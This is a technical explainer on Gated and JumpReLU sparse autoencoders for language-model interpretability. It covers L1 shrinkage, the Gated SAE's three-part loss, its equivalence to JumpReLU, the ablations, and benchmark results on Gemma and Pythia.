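# Gated and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders: separating feature detection from magnitude

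## Why one ReLU cannot both detect a feature and measure it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. For every direction, the SAE must compute whether it is present in the snapshot and, if so, how strongly. The standard design uses one function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), for both. Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which a team at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, separate the two tasks.

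### Activations as sums of directions

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from the old ones. These lists are the model's activations. Each is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Reading a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

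The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A feature is some property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) observed this in tiny networks they trained. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, arranging some as opposite pairs along a line and others as the corners of a pentagon.

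Directions packed this tightly cannot all be at right angles, so some features interfere. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adopts Elhage and colleagues' definition, under which two features interfere whenever the inner product of their directions is not zero. An active feature then also registers a little along the directions of the features it interferes with. This is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

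If this picture is right, a useful decomposition needs more directions than the space has dimensions, but should use only a few of them on any one input. Many combinations of these directions add up to the same vector, so the problem is solvable only if we require the combination to use few directions. Finding the best such combination exactly is NP-hard, so in practice everyone approximates it. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that stronger algorithms might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

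### The standard SAE

An SAE has one hidden layer of M units, called latents, where M is much larger than the number of dimensions n of the activation x. Two equations define it:

f(x) = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset from x, projects the result onto each latent's encoder direction (a row of W_enc) and adds that latent's bias to get its pre-activation. The ReLU then sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives each latent's activation. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction (a column of W_dec), sums the results and adds the offset back to get the reconstruction x̂.

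Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations, which are never negative, times a coefficient λ that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, so it has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. The L1 penalty does have a useful slope, so it serves as a substitute.

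Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the activations any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder column at length one throughout training. They used this method to train SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

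### Four measures

L0 is the average number of latents active per input across a dataset, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The other three metrics measure slightly different aspects of fidelity.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is computed only from the activations and their reconstructions. It is the mean squared error of the reconstructions divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation, so a perfect SAE has an FVU of 0 and a useless one about 1. Errors of the same size count equally, even in directions that the language model hardly uses.

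Delta LM loss brings the language model back in. The experimenter runs the model on text, replaces its activations at one site with the SAE's reconstructions, and records how much the model's prediction loss rises. Loss recovered rescales that rise. If CE stands for the model's average cross-entropy loss, then

loss recovered = 1 − (CE with SAE − CE untouched) / (CE with zeros − CE untouched)

where "with zeros" means that the experimenter overwrites the activation with a vector of zeros. Perfect reconstructions score 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

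The rescaling can mislead badly, as two SAEs in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) show. Both are standard SAEs with nearly the same L0, at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, whose loss without an SAE inserted is 2.5426. One reconstructs the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The other reconstructs the output of the layer's MLP block, which is only one of the contributions to that vector.

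| Site | L0 | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Delta LM loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 3.0281 | 19.5891 | 0.4855 | 97.15% |
| MLP output | 26.0 | 2.5682 | 2.6881 | 0.0256 | 82.36% |

The residual-stream SAE scores far better than the MLP SAE on loss recovered, yet it does about nineteen times as much damage to the model's predictions. Its score is high because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, whereas zeroing one MLP block does little harm. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the same work by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, acknowledges this problem and suggests using delta LM loss to compare sites. Within a single site the choice of measure matters much less, because one is a linear function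 of the other and both rank two designs in the same order.

These numbers are hard to interpret without L0, because an SAE can always increase fidelity by activating more latents. Researchers therefore train several SAEs with different values of λ and plot fidelity against L0. The curve through the best of them is the sparsity–fidelity frontier, and a design is an improvement if its curve shows higher fidelity at the same L0.

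### Shrinkage

The trouble with the L1 penalty shows up in the smallest possible SAE. Take one latent and one feature whose true strength is 1. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative −2(1 − f) + λ to zero gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE reconstructs 1/2 where the right answer is 1, even though it could reconstruct 1 exactly. This error does not make the representation any sparser, because the latent is active and L0 is 1 at either value of f. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. Statisticians have known about it since 1996 from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

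*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) works through this calculation and extends it slightly. For a feature of true strength g, the optimum is g − λ/2. (In the paper's version, the penalty also scales with n because the squared error is divided by n.) Every feature stronger than λ/2 therefore shrinks by the same amount, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 is 5% too weak, one of strength 1 is 50% too weak, and one of strength 0.5 or less disappears.

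Wright and Sharkey then looked for shrinkage in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. At five of its six layers, the reconstructions averaged between 84% and 89% of the length of the original activations. This suggests that the penalty causes shrinkage, but the figures somewhat overstate its effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than its input even when it has no bias, so some of the shortfall would occur without any penalty. Wright and Sharkey also found that the more often a latent fired, the more they had to scale it up afterwards, whereas the one-latent formula implies that a feature's frequency should not affect how much it shrinks. The formula evidently leaves out something that happens when many latents interfere.

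A cleaner test keeps the set of active latents fixed and checks only their strengths. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a trained SAE, then searched for the activations of its active latents that gave the best reconstruction. The search raised the activations on average for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest pre-activations.

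In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a toy network with 8 hidden dimensions. Refinement made the L1-trained SAE's activations 22.5% larger and closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap. It changed the TopK activations by 0.05%. In this small, easy setting, the L1-trained SAE mostly selected adequate latents but set their activations too low. Bal presents these figures as calibration for the easy case, and they don't show how far the result carries over to large models.

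Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that a ReLU encoder's output both detects a feature, by being zero or positive, and estimates the feature's strength. Detection needs some pressure towards sparsity, or every latent would fire all the time, but the L1 penalty only harms the estimate of strength. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) still introduce Gated and JumpReLU SAEs right after noting that the L1 penalty shrinks amplitudes.

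### A fault that remains without the penalty

A toy example in an appendix to the first Gated SAE paper suggests that the ReLU would still be a problem even if something other than the penalty enforced sparsity.

Let p be the projection of the model's activation onto a fixed encoder direction for one feature. Even when the feature is off, p is noisy because many other features are active and their directions are not orthogonal to this feature's direction. Suppose p is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is off, and with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is on. Suppose also that the feature is on half the time.

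A ReLU latent with slope m and bias b outputs mp + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. With t = −b/m, this output is m(p − t) when p > t and zero otherwise. The same value t is therefore both the threshold for firing and the zero point for measuring magnitude.

The latent measures the feature correctly when t is 0, but it then fires on half of all inputs from which the feature is absent. Raising t to 1 cuts these false alarms to about 16% of those inputs and misses only about 2% of the "on" cases. However, the latent now outputs the projection minus 1, so a typical "on" projection of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the slope corrects only that value, because it also doubles every deviation from the average.

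What the latent needs is a cut at 1 and an origin at 0. A function with a jump in it can have both:

| | ReLU, t = 0 | ReLU, t = 1 | ReLU, t = 1, slope doubled | Jump at 1, origin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output when p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output when p = 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Output when p = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Output when p = 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Fires with feature off | 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
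| Silent with feature on | under 0.01% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

This argument does not depend on an L1 penalty. A ReLU with t = 0 would do very well if only accuracy mattered. The conflict arises when a low L0 is also required, however it is achieved, because a fixed ReLU latent can fire less often only if t rises, and t is also the point from which it measures. The drawback of the jump is that the remaining false alarms pass through at full strength. A stray projection of 1.2 produces an output of 1.2, whereas the plain ReLU with t = 1 would have produced 0.2.

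Neel Nanda, who wrote the appendix, offers the example as intuition and warns that it "has not been empirically tested, and could be totally off". Some of its simplifications are plainly false. The example holds the encoder direction fixed, but training can change it. Many features may also be close to yes-or-no, in which case exact strengths would matter less, though Nanda suspects that models use the strength to track their confidence. The example also has the feature on half the time, while real features are on far less often, and this difference probably makes the ReLU look better than it is. If the feature were on for one input in a hundred, a cut at 1 would give about sixteen false alarms for every correct firing. Training would then favor a higher cut, and the ReLU's origin would have to move with it.

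The function in the last column of the table is a JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it as

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

Here z is the pre-activation, θ is a positive threshold, and H is the Heaviside step function, which equals 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative. The output is zero when z is below θ and equals z when z is above θ. Each latent has its own θ, and with θ = 0 the function would reduce to the ordinary ReLU. The encoder's bias still sets the zero point from which magnitude is measured, but it no longer has to set the threshold for activation. The function predates its use in SAEs. Konda and colleagues used it in 2015 as "TRec", and the name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 proposal by Erichson and colleagues for defending networks against adversarial attacks.

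This function is hard to train because the step function H is flat on both sides of its jump. Moving the threshold θ slightly does not change the loss on any given input, so ordinary gradient descent cannot learn where to put it. The Gated SAE solves this by training a separate pathway for detection, and the JumpReLU SAE by substituting an artificial derivative near the jump.

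## The Gated encoder and its three-part loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the Gated SAE in April 2024. It keeps the standard decoder but changes the encoder and the loss. A standard latent computes one number from the activation, while a Gated latent computes two, one to determine whether it fires and the other to determine how strongly. The design borrows from Gated Linear Units, an older type of network layer that multiplies the output of one linear map by a gating signal from another.

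### Two pathways

The encoder is

f̃(x) = H( W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate ) ⊙ ReLU( W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag )

Here H is the step function, applied to each latent separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The part before ⊙ is the gate pathway. It subtracts the decoder's offset from x, multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives a list of gate pre-activations, π_gate(x), with one entry per latent. H then turns each entry into 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The magnitude pathway applies its own matrix and bias to the same centred activation, then a ReLU. The product of the two pathways' outputs goes to the decoder.

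Three latents with made-up numbers show the possible cases:

| Latent | Gate pre-activation | Gate | Magnitude pre-activation | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| B | −0.3 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Latent A fires at 2.1. Only the sign of its gate pre-activation affects the output, so a value of 40 would have given the same result as 0.4. Latent B would fire in a standard SAE with the same magnitude weights, but here its gate is closed, so its output is zero. Latent C's gate is open, but its output is also zero because its magnitude after the ReLU is zero.

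### Sharing the directions

With two independent matrices, the encoder would have twice as many weights as a standard one, and the whole SAE about 50% more. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by making each row of the magnitude matrix a rescaled copy of the matching row of the gate matrix:

(W_mag)_ij = exp(r_mag)_i · (W_gate)_ij

The vector r_mag holds one learned number per latent. That number's exponential is always positive, so the latent's two encoder rows point in the same direction and can differ only in length. Each latent has one encoder direction, one rescaling factor and two biases, which makes two more parameters than a standard latent. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on activations of 3,072 dimensions, an independent second matrix would add about 403 million weights. Tying the matrices reduces the total addition to 262,144 parameters. It also saves computation, because the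 encoder projects the activation onto each direction only once.

The price is that a tied latent cannot detect a feature along one direction and measure it along another.

### Why the obvious loss fails

The natural way to train this encoder is to keep the standard loss and move the sparsity penalty onto the gate:

L_incorrect(x) = ‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ ‖f_gate(x)‖₁

where f_gate(x) is the list of zeros and ones that comes out of the step function. The sum of that list is the number of open gates. The penalty would therefore be almost exactly L0, and it would cost a latent the same to fire at 0.1 as at 10, so it would cause no shrinkage.

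The penalty has no gradient with respect to any parameter, because the step function is flat on both sides of its jump. Gradient descent therefore cannot use it, and multiplying λ by ten would not change training. The reconstruction term also provides no gradient for opening latent B's gate, even if opening it would improve the reconstruction, because a tiny change in the gate pre-activation leaves the gate closed.

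A smooth gate such as a sigmoid would let gradients through, as a commenter noted on the LessWrong post where Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the design. But a sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so without a further cut-off, every latent with a positive magnitude would stay slightly active.

### The three terms

The loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use instead keeps the hard step in the encoder and trains the gate through its pre-activations:

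L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖²

The first term is the error of the SAE's actual reconstruction. It trains the decoder and the magnitude pathway, with no sparsity penalty on the activations or the decoder.

The second term is the L1 penalty, which now acts on the positive parts of the gate pre-activations. Because these change smoothly, the penalty has a gradient that pushes them down.

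On every input that opens a latent's gate, the penalty lowers b_gate, and no other term in the loss so far can raise it again. The first term still sends a gradient to the shared encoder direction through the magnitude pathway, but only on inputs where the gate is already open, and that gradient does not depend on whether opening the gate was worthwhile. One reader on LessWrong guessed that the pre-activations would become tiny but stay positive where the latents were needed, which would keep the penalty close to zero. A reply explained that the outcome would be worse, because the easiest way to minimize the penalty is to shut every gate.

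The third term, the auxiliary loss, prevents this. It measures how well the decoder reconstructs x when given the same rectified gate pre-activations in place of the latent activations. A gate that stays shut when its feature is present now raises the loss. The decoder is "frozen" in this term, meaning that training treats its current weights as constants, so the auxiliary loss cannot change them.

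*Improving Sparse Decomposition* prints pseudo-code for the loss, and from it one can work out which term reaches which parameter in the tied version:

| Parameter | Reconstruction | L1 penalty | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder directions (W_gate) | yes, through the magnitudes | yes | yes |
| Gate bias (b_gate) | no | yes | yes |
| Rescaling and magnitude bias (r_mag, b_mag) | yes | no | no |
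| Decoder directions (W_dec) | yes | no | no |
| Decoder offset (b_dec) | yes | yes, through input centring | yes, through input centring |

The two pathways are only partly separate. The penalty does not directly affect the decoder directions, the rescaling factors or the magnitude biases, but it does act on the encoder directions, which both pathways share. It can therefore still change the direction along which a latent measures its feature. It also slightly affects b_dec, because the encoder subtracts b_dec from its input and the code does not block the gradient there.

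The one-latent example from the previous section shows why shrinkage nevertheless need not reach the output. Take a feature of strength 1, a decoder direction of length one and biases of zero. Let a be the gate pre-activation and ρ = exp(r_mag) the rescaling factor. The loss is

(1 − ρa)² + λa + (1 − a)²

With λ = 1, the last two terms are smallest at a = 1/2, the same shrunken value that a standard SAE would output. But the Gated SAE outputs ρa, and training can set ρ to 2. The output is then 1, as it should be, and the first term is zero. The penalty still affects detection, because for a feature of strength λ/2 or less, the last two terms push the pre-activation to zero, which shuts the gate.

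The last two terms of the full loss are the loss of a standard SAE that uses the Gated SAE's decoder. Some readers found this unsatisfying because reconstructing the input well from the gate pre-activations is not a goal in itself. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that L1-penalised reconstruction was already known to train a standard encoder to detect which features are present, even though it gets their strengths wrong. They therefore had good reason to expect it to train the gate, but they allowed that other tasks might work better.

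Another reader asked what the step function adds, and suggested multiplying each standard activation by a learned factor instead. That would also undo shrinkage in the example above. The reply was that L1 causes other biases besides shrinkage, so it is best to treat the gate pre-activations as "tainted" and use as little of them as possible. The step function uses only one bit from each, whether it is positive.

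The thread contains an argument for the auxiliary loss but no experiment without it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later ran one on a related design and found that the encoder could not train properly on the language model Pythia-1B without the auxiliary loss.

A standard SAE runs its encoder and decoder once per training step, whereas a Gated SAE runs the decoder a second time for the auxiliary reconstruction. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, this increases computation per step by 50%. Total training time usually grows by much less, because a large part of it is spent running the language model to produce activations or reading stored ones from disk. The auxiliary reconstruction is used only during training, so it adds no computation afterward.

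### The same encoder as one layer with a jump

With tied weights, the two-pathway encoder is equivalent to a single linear layer followed by a JumpReLU.

Consider one latent. Let u be the projection of the centred activation onto the latent's row of W_gate, and let ρ = exp(r_mag) as before. The magnitude pre-activation is

z = ρu + b_mag

and the gate is open when

u + b_gate > 0

Because ρ is positive, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality, so the gate is open when ρu + ρb_gate > 0. Adding b_mag − ρb_gate to both sides turns the left-hand side into z:

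z > b_mag − ρb_gate

The gate is therefore open exactly when the magnitude pre-activation exceeds a fixed number, which is the threshold

θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) · b_gate

Suppose the rescaling factor is 2, b_gate is −1 and b_mag is 0.5. Then θ = 0.5 − 2 × (−1) = 2.5. Computing the output by both routes gives the same answer:

| Projection u | Gate pre-activation u − 1 | Magnitude z = 2u + 0.5 | Gated output | Is z above 2.5? | JumpReLU output |
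|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.3 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | yes | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | yes | 4.5 |

This latent can output zero or anything above 2.5, but nothing in between.

The formula also gives a negative θ when b_mag is smaller than ρb_gate. The gate then opens before the magnitude becomes positive, as for latent C in the first table, so the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU. The jump also vanishes at θ = 0. The loss does not force a latent's threshold to be positive.

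After training, one can discard the gate pathway, keep W_mag and b_mag as an ordinary encoder, and store one threshold θ per latent. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) describes tied Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs as mathematically equivalent, differing only in their training loss. Since θ depends on b_gate, the L1 penalty helps set a Gated SAE's thresholds.

The equivalence also shows that a tied Gated latent has one more quantity than it needs to compute its output. It has a direction, two biases and a rescaling factor, while a JumpReLU latent has a direction, a bias and a threshold. Doubling the gate row and b_gate while halving ρ leaves z and θ unchanged, so the output stays the same on every input, but the L1 penalty doubles. The fourth quantity can therefore make a difference only during training.

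The jump complicates some uses of the trained SAE. For example, integrated gradients estimates the effect of changing a latent by adding up derivatives along a path. In the example above, moving z from 2 to 3 raises the latent's output from 0 to 3, but the derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so adding up derivatives gives a change of only 0.5. A reader suggested that sampling enough points near the jump would solve this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that a method that only takes derivatives misses the jump entirely, though they said they had not fully worked through the maths.

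### Removing the parts one at a time

A Gated SAE differs from a standard one in several ways, so its better results (similar reconstruction with about half as many active latents at many sites) could come from an incidental detail. To check, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained altered versions of the Gated SAE on the MLP neuron activations of GELU-1L, a small one-layer language model. They trained each version at several values of λ and compared the curves of loss recovered against L0.

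Performance fell when the decoder was unfrozen in the auxiliary loss, which fits the reasoning for freezing it. The auxiliary loss reconstructs x from activations that the L1 penalty has shrunk, and the best decoder for those activations may not be the best one for accurate magnitudes. Unfreezing the decoder therefore lets the penalty influence the decoder directions indirectly, even though the L1 term does not contain them.

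Another version had no r_mag, so both pathways used identical rows and could differ only in their biases. It performed slightly worse. The encoder could still represent every function it could before, since setting b_gate = b_mag − θ produces any threshold, so the drop must come from training. Without r_mag, anything that shrinks the gate row shrinks the magnitudes by the same factor, and only the bias b_mag can compensate. The drop may have been small because, in the one-latent formula, shrinkage subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every feature that survives, and a bias can correct that error.

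The last version untied the two matrices completely and performed slightly worse, even though an untied encoder can do everything a tied one can and more. This again suggests that the difference comes from training. One plausible reason is that an untied gate matrix receives no gradient from the main reconstruction, so its directions depend entirely on the L1 penalty and the auxiliary loss. With tying, the main reconstruction also shapes them. At least in this model, using the same direction to detect and to measure did no visible harm, which had been the main worry about tying.

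The paper concludes that every key part of the method was necessary for strong performance. This slightly overstates the results, since its first version says that r_mag contributes "somewhat (but not critically)". All three comparisons also come from one site in a one-layer model. The frozen decoder had the clearest support of the three choices, but the same team soon found they could drop it.

### A variant without the frozen decoder

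The original recipe has two inconvenient features besides the auxiliary loss. Like the standard recipe, it must keep every decoder column at length one so that rescaling alone cannot lower the L1 penalty. It also relies on resampling, periodically reinitialising latents that have almost stopped firing. Each resampling shifts L0 and loss recovered and requires a new learning-rate warm-up, which makes it harder to compare training settings.

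Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed a different penalty for standard SAEs in 2024. It multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column, ‖d_i‖, before adding them up:

S(f) = Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

Rescaling leaves this sum unchanged, so fixing the lengths is unnecessary. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, or RI-L1, and apply it to the rectified gate pre-activations of a Gated SAE. They also unfreeze the decoder in the auxiliary loss and stop resampling.

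They trained both kinds of Gated SAE, each with about 131,000 latents, on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens. The variant had a similar sparsity–fidelity trade-off to the original and avoided dead latents without resampling. Even with resampling, the original loss left around 40% of latents dead at layer 20, meaning they fired on fewer than one token in ten million.

This seems to contradict the ablation, in which unfreezing the decoder hurt performance. An earlier LessWrong comment by Rajamanoharan and colleagues largely resolves the conflict. They found that, with the new penalty, letting gradients reach the decoder in both the penalty and the auxiliary loss works about as well as blocking them in both, and that either option is definitely better than blocking them in only one.

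The one-latent example suggests a reason. Let d be the length of the decoder column, so the penalty is λad and the output's contribution to the reconstruction is ρad. If the penalty can change d but the auxiliary loss cannot, training can keep lowering the penalty by shrinking d. The main reconstruction loss doesn't prevent this, because ρ can grow to compensate. If the auxiliary loss can also change d, shrinking the column worsens the auxiliary reconstruction, and the penalty and auxiliary loss balance at ad = 1 − λ/2.

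The GELU-1L ablation had the opposite mismatch. The plain L1 penalty does not include the decoder, so unfreezing the decoder in the auxiliary loss let that loss train it while the penalty did not. The decoder columns were held at unit length, so they could not keep shrinking, but the auxiliary loss could still change their directions, and performance fell.

The ablation therefore supports freezing the decoder under a plain L1 penalty, but it does not show that a Gated SAE needs to keep L1 from acting on its decoder to work well. The variant applies the penalty directly to the decoder, yet Rajamanoharan and colleagues found it only marginally worse than the original and suggested that the difference may be worth accepting for a simpler training loop. The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, however, because the penalty, the constraint on column lengths and the use of resampling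 also changed.

A separate team arrived at nearly the same variant for medical images. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on the output of an image model for chest X-rays. Their Gated SAE used the norm-weighted penalty and an unfrozen decoder. It also left out the subtraction of b_dec from the input, which closes the small leak of the L1 penalty into that offset. Against a ReLU SAE with the same kind of penalty, it was both sparser and more accurate:

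| SAE | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, norm-weighted L1 | 15.7 | 81.3% |
| Gated, norm-weighted L1, unfrozen decoder | 13.6 | 84.3% |

Abdulaal and colleagues did not resample. Every latent fired at least once on their dataset, but this is a much looser test of whether a latent is alive than the one-in-ten-million criterion. The table compares one SAE of each kind, each trained at a single value of λ, and does not include a Gated SAE with a frozen decoder. The results are still useful evidence that the gate can improve on a ReLU encoder, on images as well as text, when the L1 penalty affects the decoder.

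## What Gated autoencoders gained, and why

To measure the gate's effect, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated and standard SAEs on three language models: the one-layer GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They used the MLP neuron activations in GELU-1L, and the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma, for 28 sites in all. At each site they trained several SAEs of each kind with different values of λ, then measured L0 and loss recovered on more than a million held-out tokens.

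The standard SAEs used as baselines had 50% more latents than the Gated SAEs, because a Gated SAE needs up to 50% more computation per training step. On Gemma-7B, the baselines had 196,608 latents and the Gated SAEs had 131,072. Wider SAEs generally reconstruct better, so the Gated SAEs' advantage would have been larger at equal width.

### About half the active latents

The standard SAE from the first section, at layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, recovers 97.15% of the loss with an L0 of 27.8. A Gated SAE recovers 97.14% with an L0 of 12.3. At about the same sparsity, with an L0 of 28.0, a Gated SAE recovers 98.53%, an increase of only 1.38 percentage points, but it cuts the delta LM loss from 0.49 to 0.25.

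Other sites show similar gaps. The pairs below come from the paper's full results and match closely on loss recovered:

| Site | Baseline L0 | Baseline loss recovered | Gated L0 | Gated loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 12.3 | 97.14% |
| Gemma-7B MLP output, layer 20 | 56.8 | 87.23% | 24.4 | 87.81% |
| Gemma-7B attention output, layer 20 | 32.6 | 85.95% | 14.8 | 85.85% |
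| Pythia-2.8B residual stream, layer 4 | 28.1 | 98.67% | 16.2 | 98.83% |
| Pythia-2.8B MLP output, layer 12 | 16.2 | 71.94% | 8.2 | 72.10% |
| Pythia-2.8B attention output, layer 16 | 63.0 | 81.78% | 20.8 | 81.80% |

In the last row, the Gated SAE has 32,768 latents, a sixth as many as the baseline, yet needs only a third of the baseline's L0.

A separate team at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues, reached the same ranking in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained several designs with 32,768 latents each and found that Gated SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and squared error than ReLU SAEs. By 2026, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* described the Gated SAE as a common baseline.

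### Sites where the comparison breaks down

According to the paper's main text, Gated SAEs improve on the baseline at every site, but an appendix mentions one exception among Gemma's MLP and residual-stream sites without naming it. Judging by the results, it is probably the MLP output at layer 27, where a baseline with an L0 of 20.5 recovers 95.05% and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovers 94.14%. Neither SAE trained properly there, with under 2% of the baseline's latents and about 6% of the Gated SAE's alive. Gated SAEs are ahead again by an L0 of 23.

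The attention output at layer 27 is stranger, because many SAEs there recover more than 100% of the loss. One baseline has an L0 that rounds to zero, so it outputs little more than its fixed offset. Yet replacing the real activations with its output lowers Gemma's loss from 2.54 to 2.43. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to the text they used, which differed from Gemma's pretraining data. On that text, replacing this site's activations with their mean improves the model's predictions. A more faithful SAE can therefore score worse, so results at this site can't be used to rank the two designs.

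There are also near-ties at high L0. At layer 20's attention output, a baseline with an L0 of 148.6 recovers 95.01%, slightly more than a Gated SAE with an L0 of 178.0, at 94.71%. The difference in the model's loss is 0.0001, so it hardly counts against the Gated design, but "better at any fixed level of sparsity" is a little too strong. (Four Gated runs with very low penalties also have a negative L0 in the paper's results, which is impossible. None of them matters for the comparisons here.)

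Dead latents are a bigger worry because they exaggerate the gain at some sites. At layer 6 of Gemma's residual stream, a Gated SAE matches a baseline while using about a sixth of the L0 (4.3 against 25.4). But only 39% of that baseline's latents were alive, against 98% of the Gated SAE's, so the baseline had about 76,000 live latents and the Gated SAE about 128,000, even though the baseline was nominally wider. At layer 27, no residual-stream baseline had more than about 3% of its latents alive.

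It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the gate. The two kinds of SAE also differed in learning rate, and on the larger models the baselines used a rescaled reconstruction loss. A more thorough search of training settings might have improved some baselines. The layer 20 residual-stream result is more reliable, because 88% of that baseline's latents were alive, giving it more live latents than the Gated SAE it was compared with.

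### Measuring shrinkage

If the design works as intended, Gated SAEs should also stop underestimating magnitudes. Raw length is a poor test of this, as the first section noted, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead asked how far the reconstructions are from their own best scale. They define the relative reconstruction bias γ as the number that minimises

E ‖x̂/γ − x‖²

where E is the average over the dataset. Setting the derivative to zero gives

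γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

A γ of 1 means no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, and a γ below 1 means the reconstructions are too short. In the one-latent example from the first section, where x is 1 and the SAE outputs 1/2, γ is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2.

During training it is easier to track the squared error than the inner product x̂ · x, so the paper also gives an equivalent form:

γ = 2E‖x̂‖² / ( E‖x̂‖² + E‖x‖² − E‖x̂ − x‖² )

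The first version of the paper had this formula wrong, and the interpretability researcher Sam Marks spotted the error. The correction hardly changed the results, because the two formulas agree when γ is 1 and differ only slightly when γ is near 1.

Setting γ to 1 in this form shows that an unbiased SAE must satisfy E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x̂ − x‖². If its squared error is 20% of the input's squared length, its reconstructions will typically be about 89% as long as the inputs even with no shrinkage, so raw length is a misleading measure of shrinkage.

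At layer 20 of Gemma's residual stream, γ separates the two designs clearly:

| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.4 | 91.87% | 0.773 |
| Baseline | 16.0 | 94.48% | 0.810 |
| Baseline | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.879 |
| Gated | 8.2 | 96.15% | 1.004 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.997 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 0.997 |

As the theory predicts, the baselines' reconstructions shrink more when the penalty gets stronger and L0 falls, while the Gated SAEs stay within half a percent of 1. The pattern is the same in GELU-1L and Pythia-2.8B.

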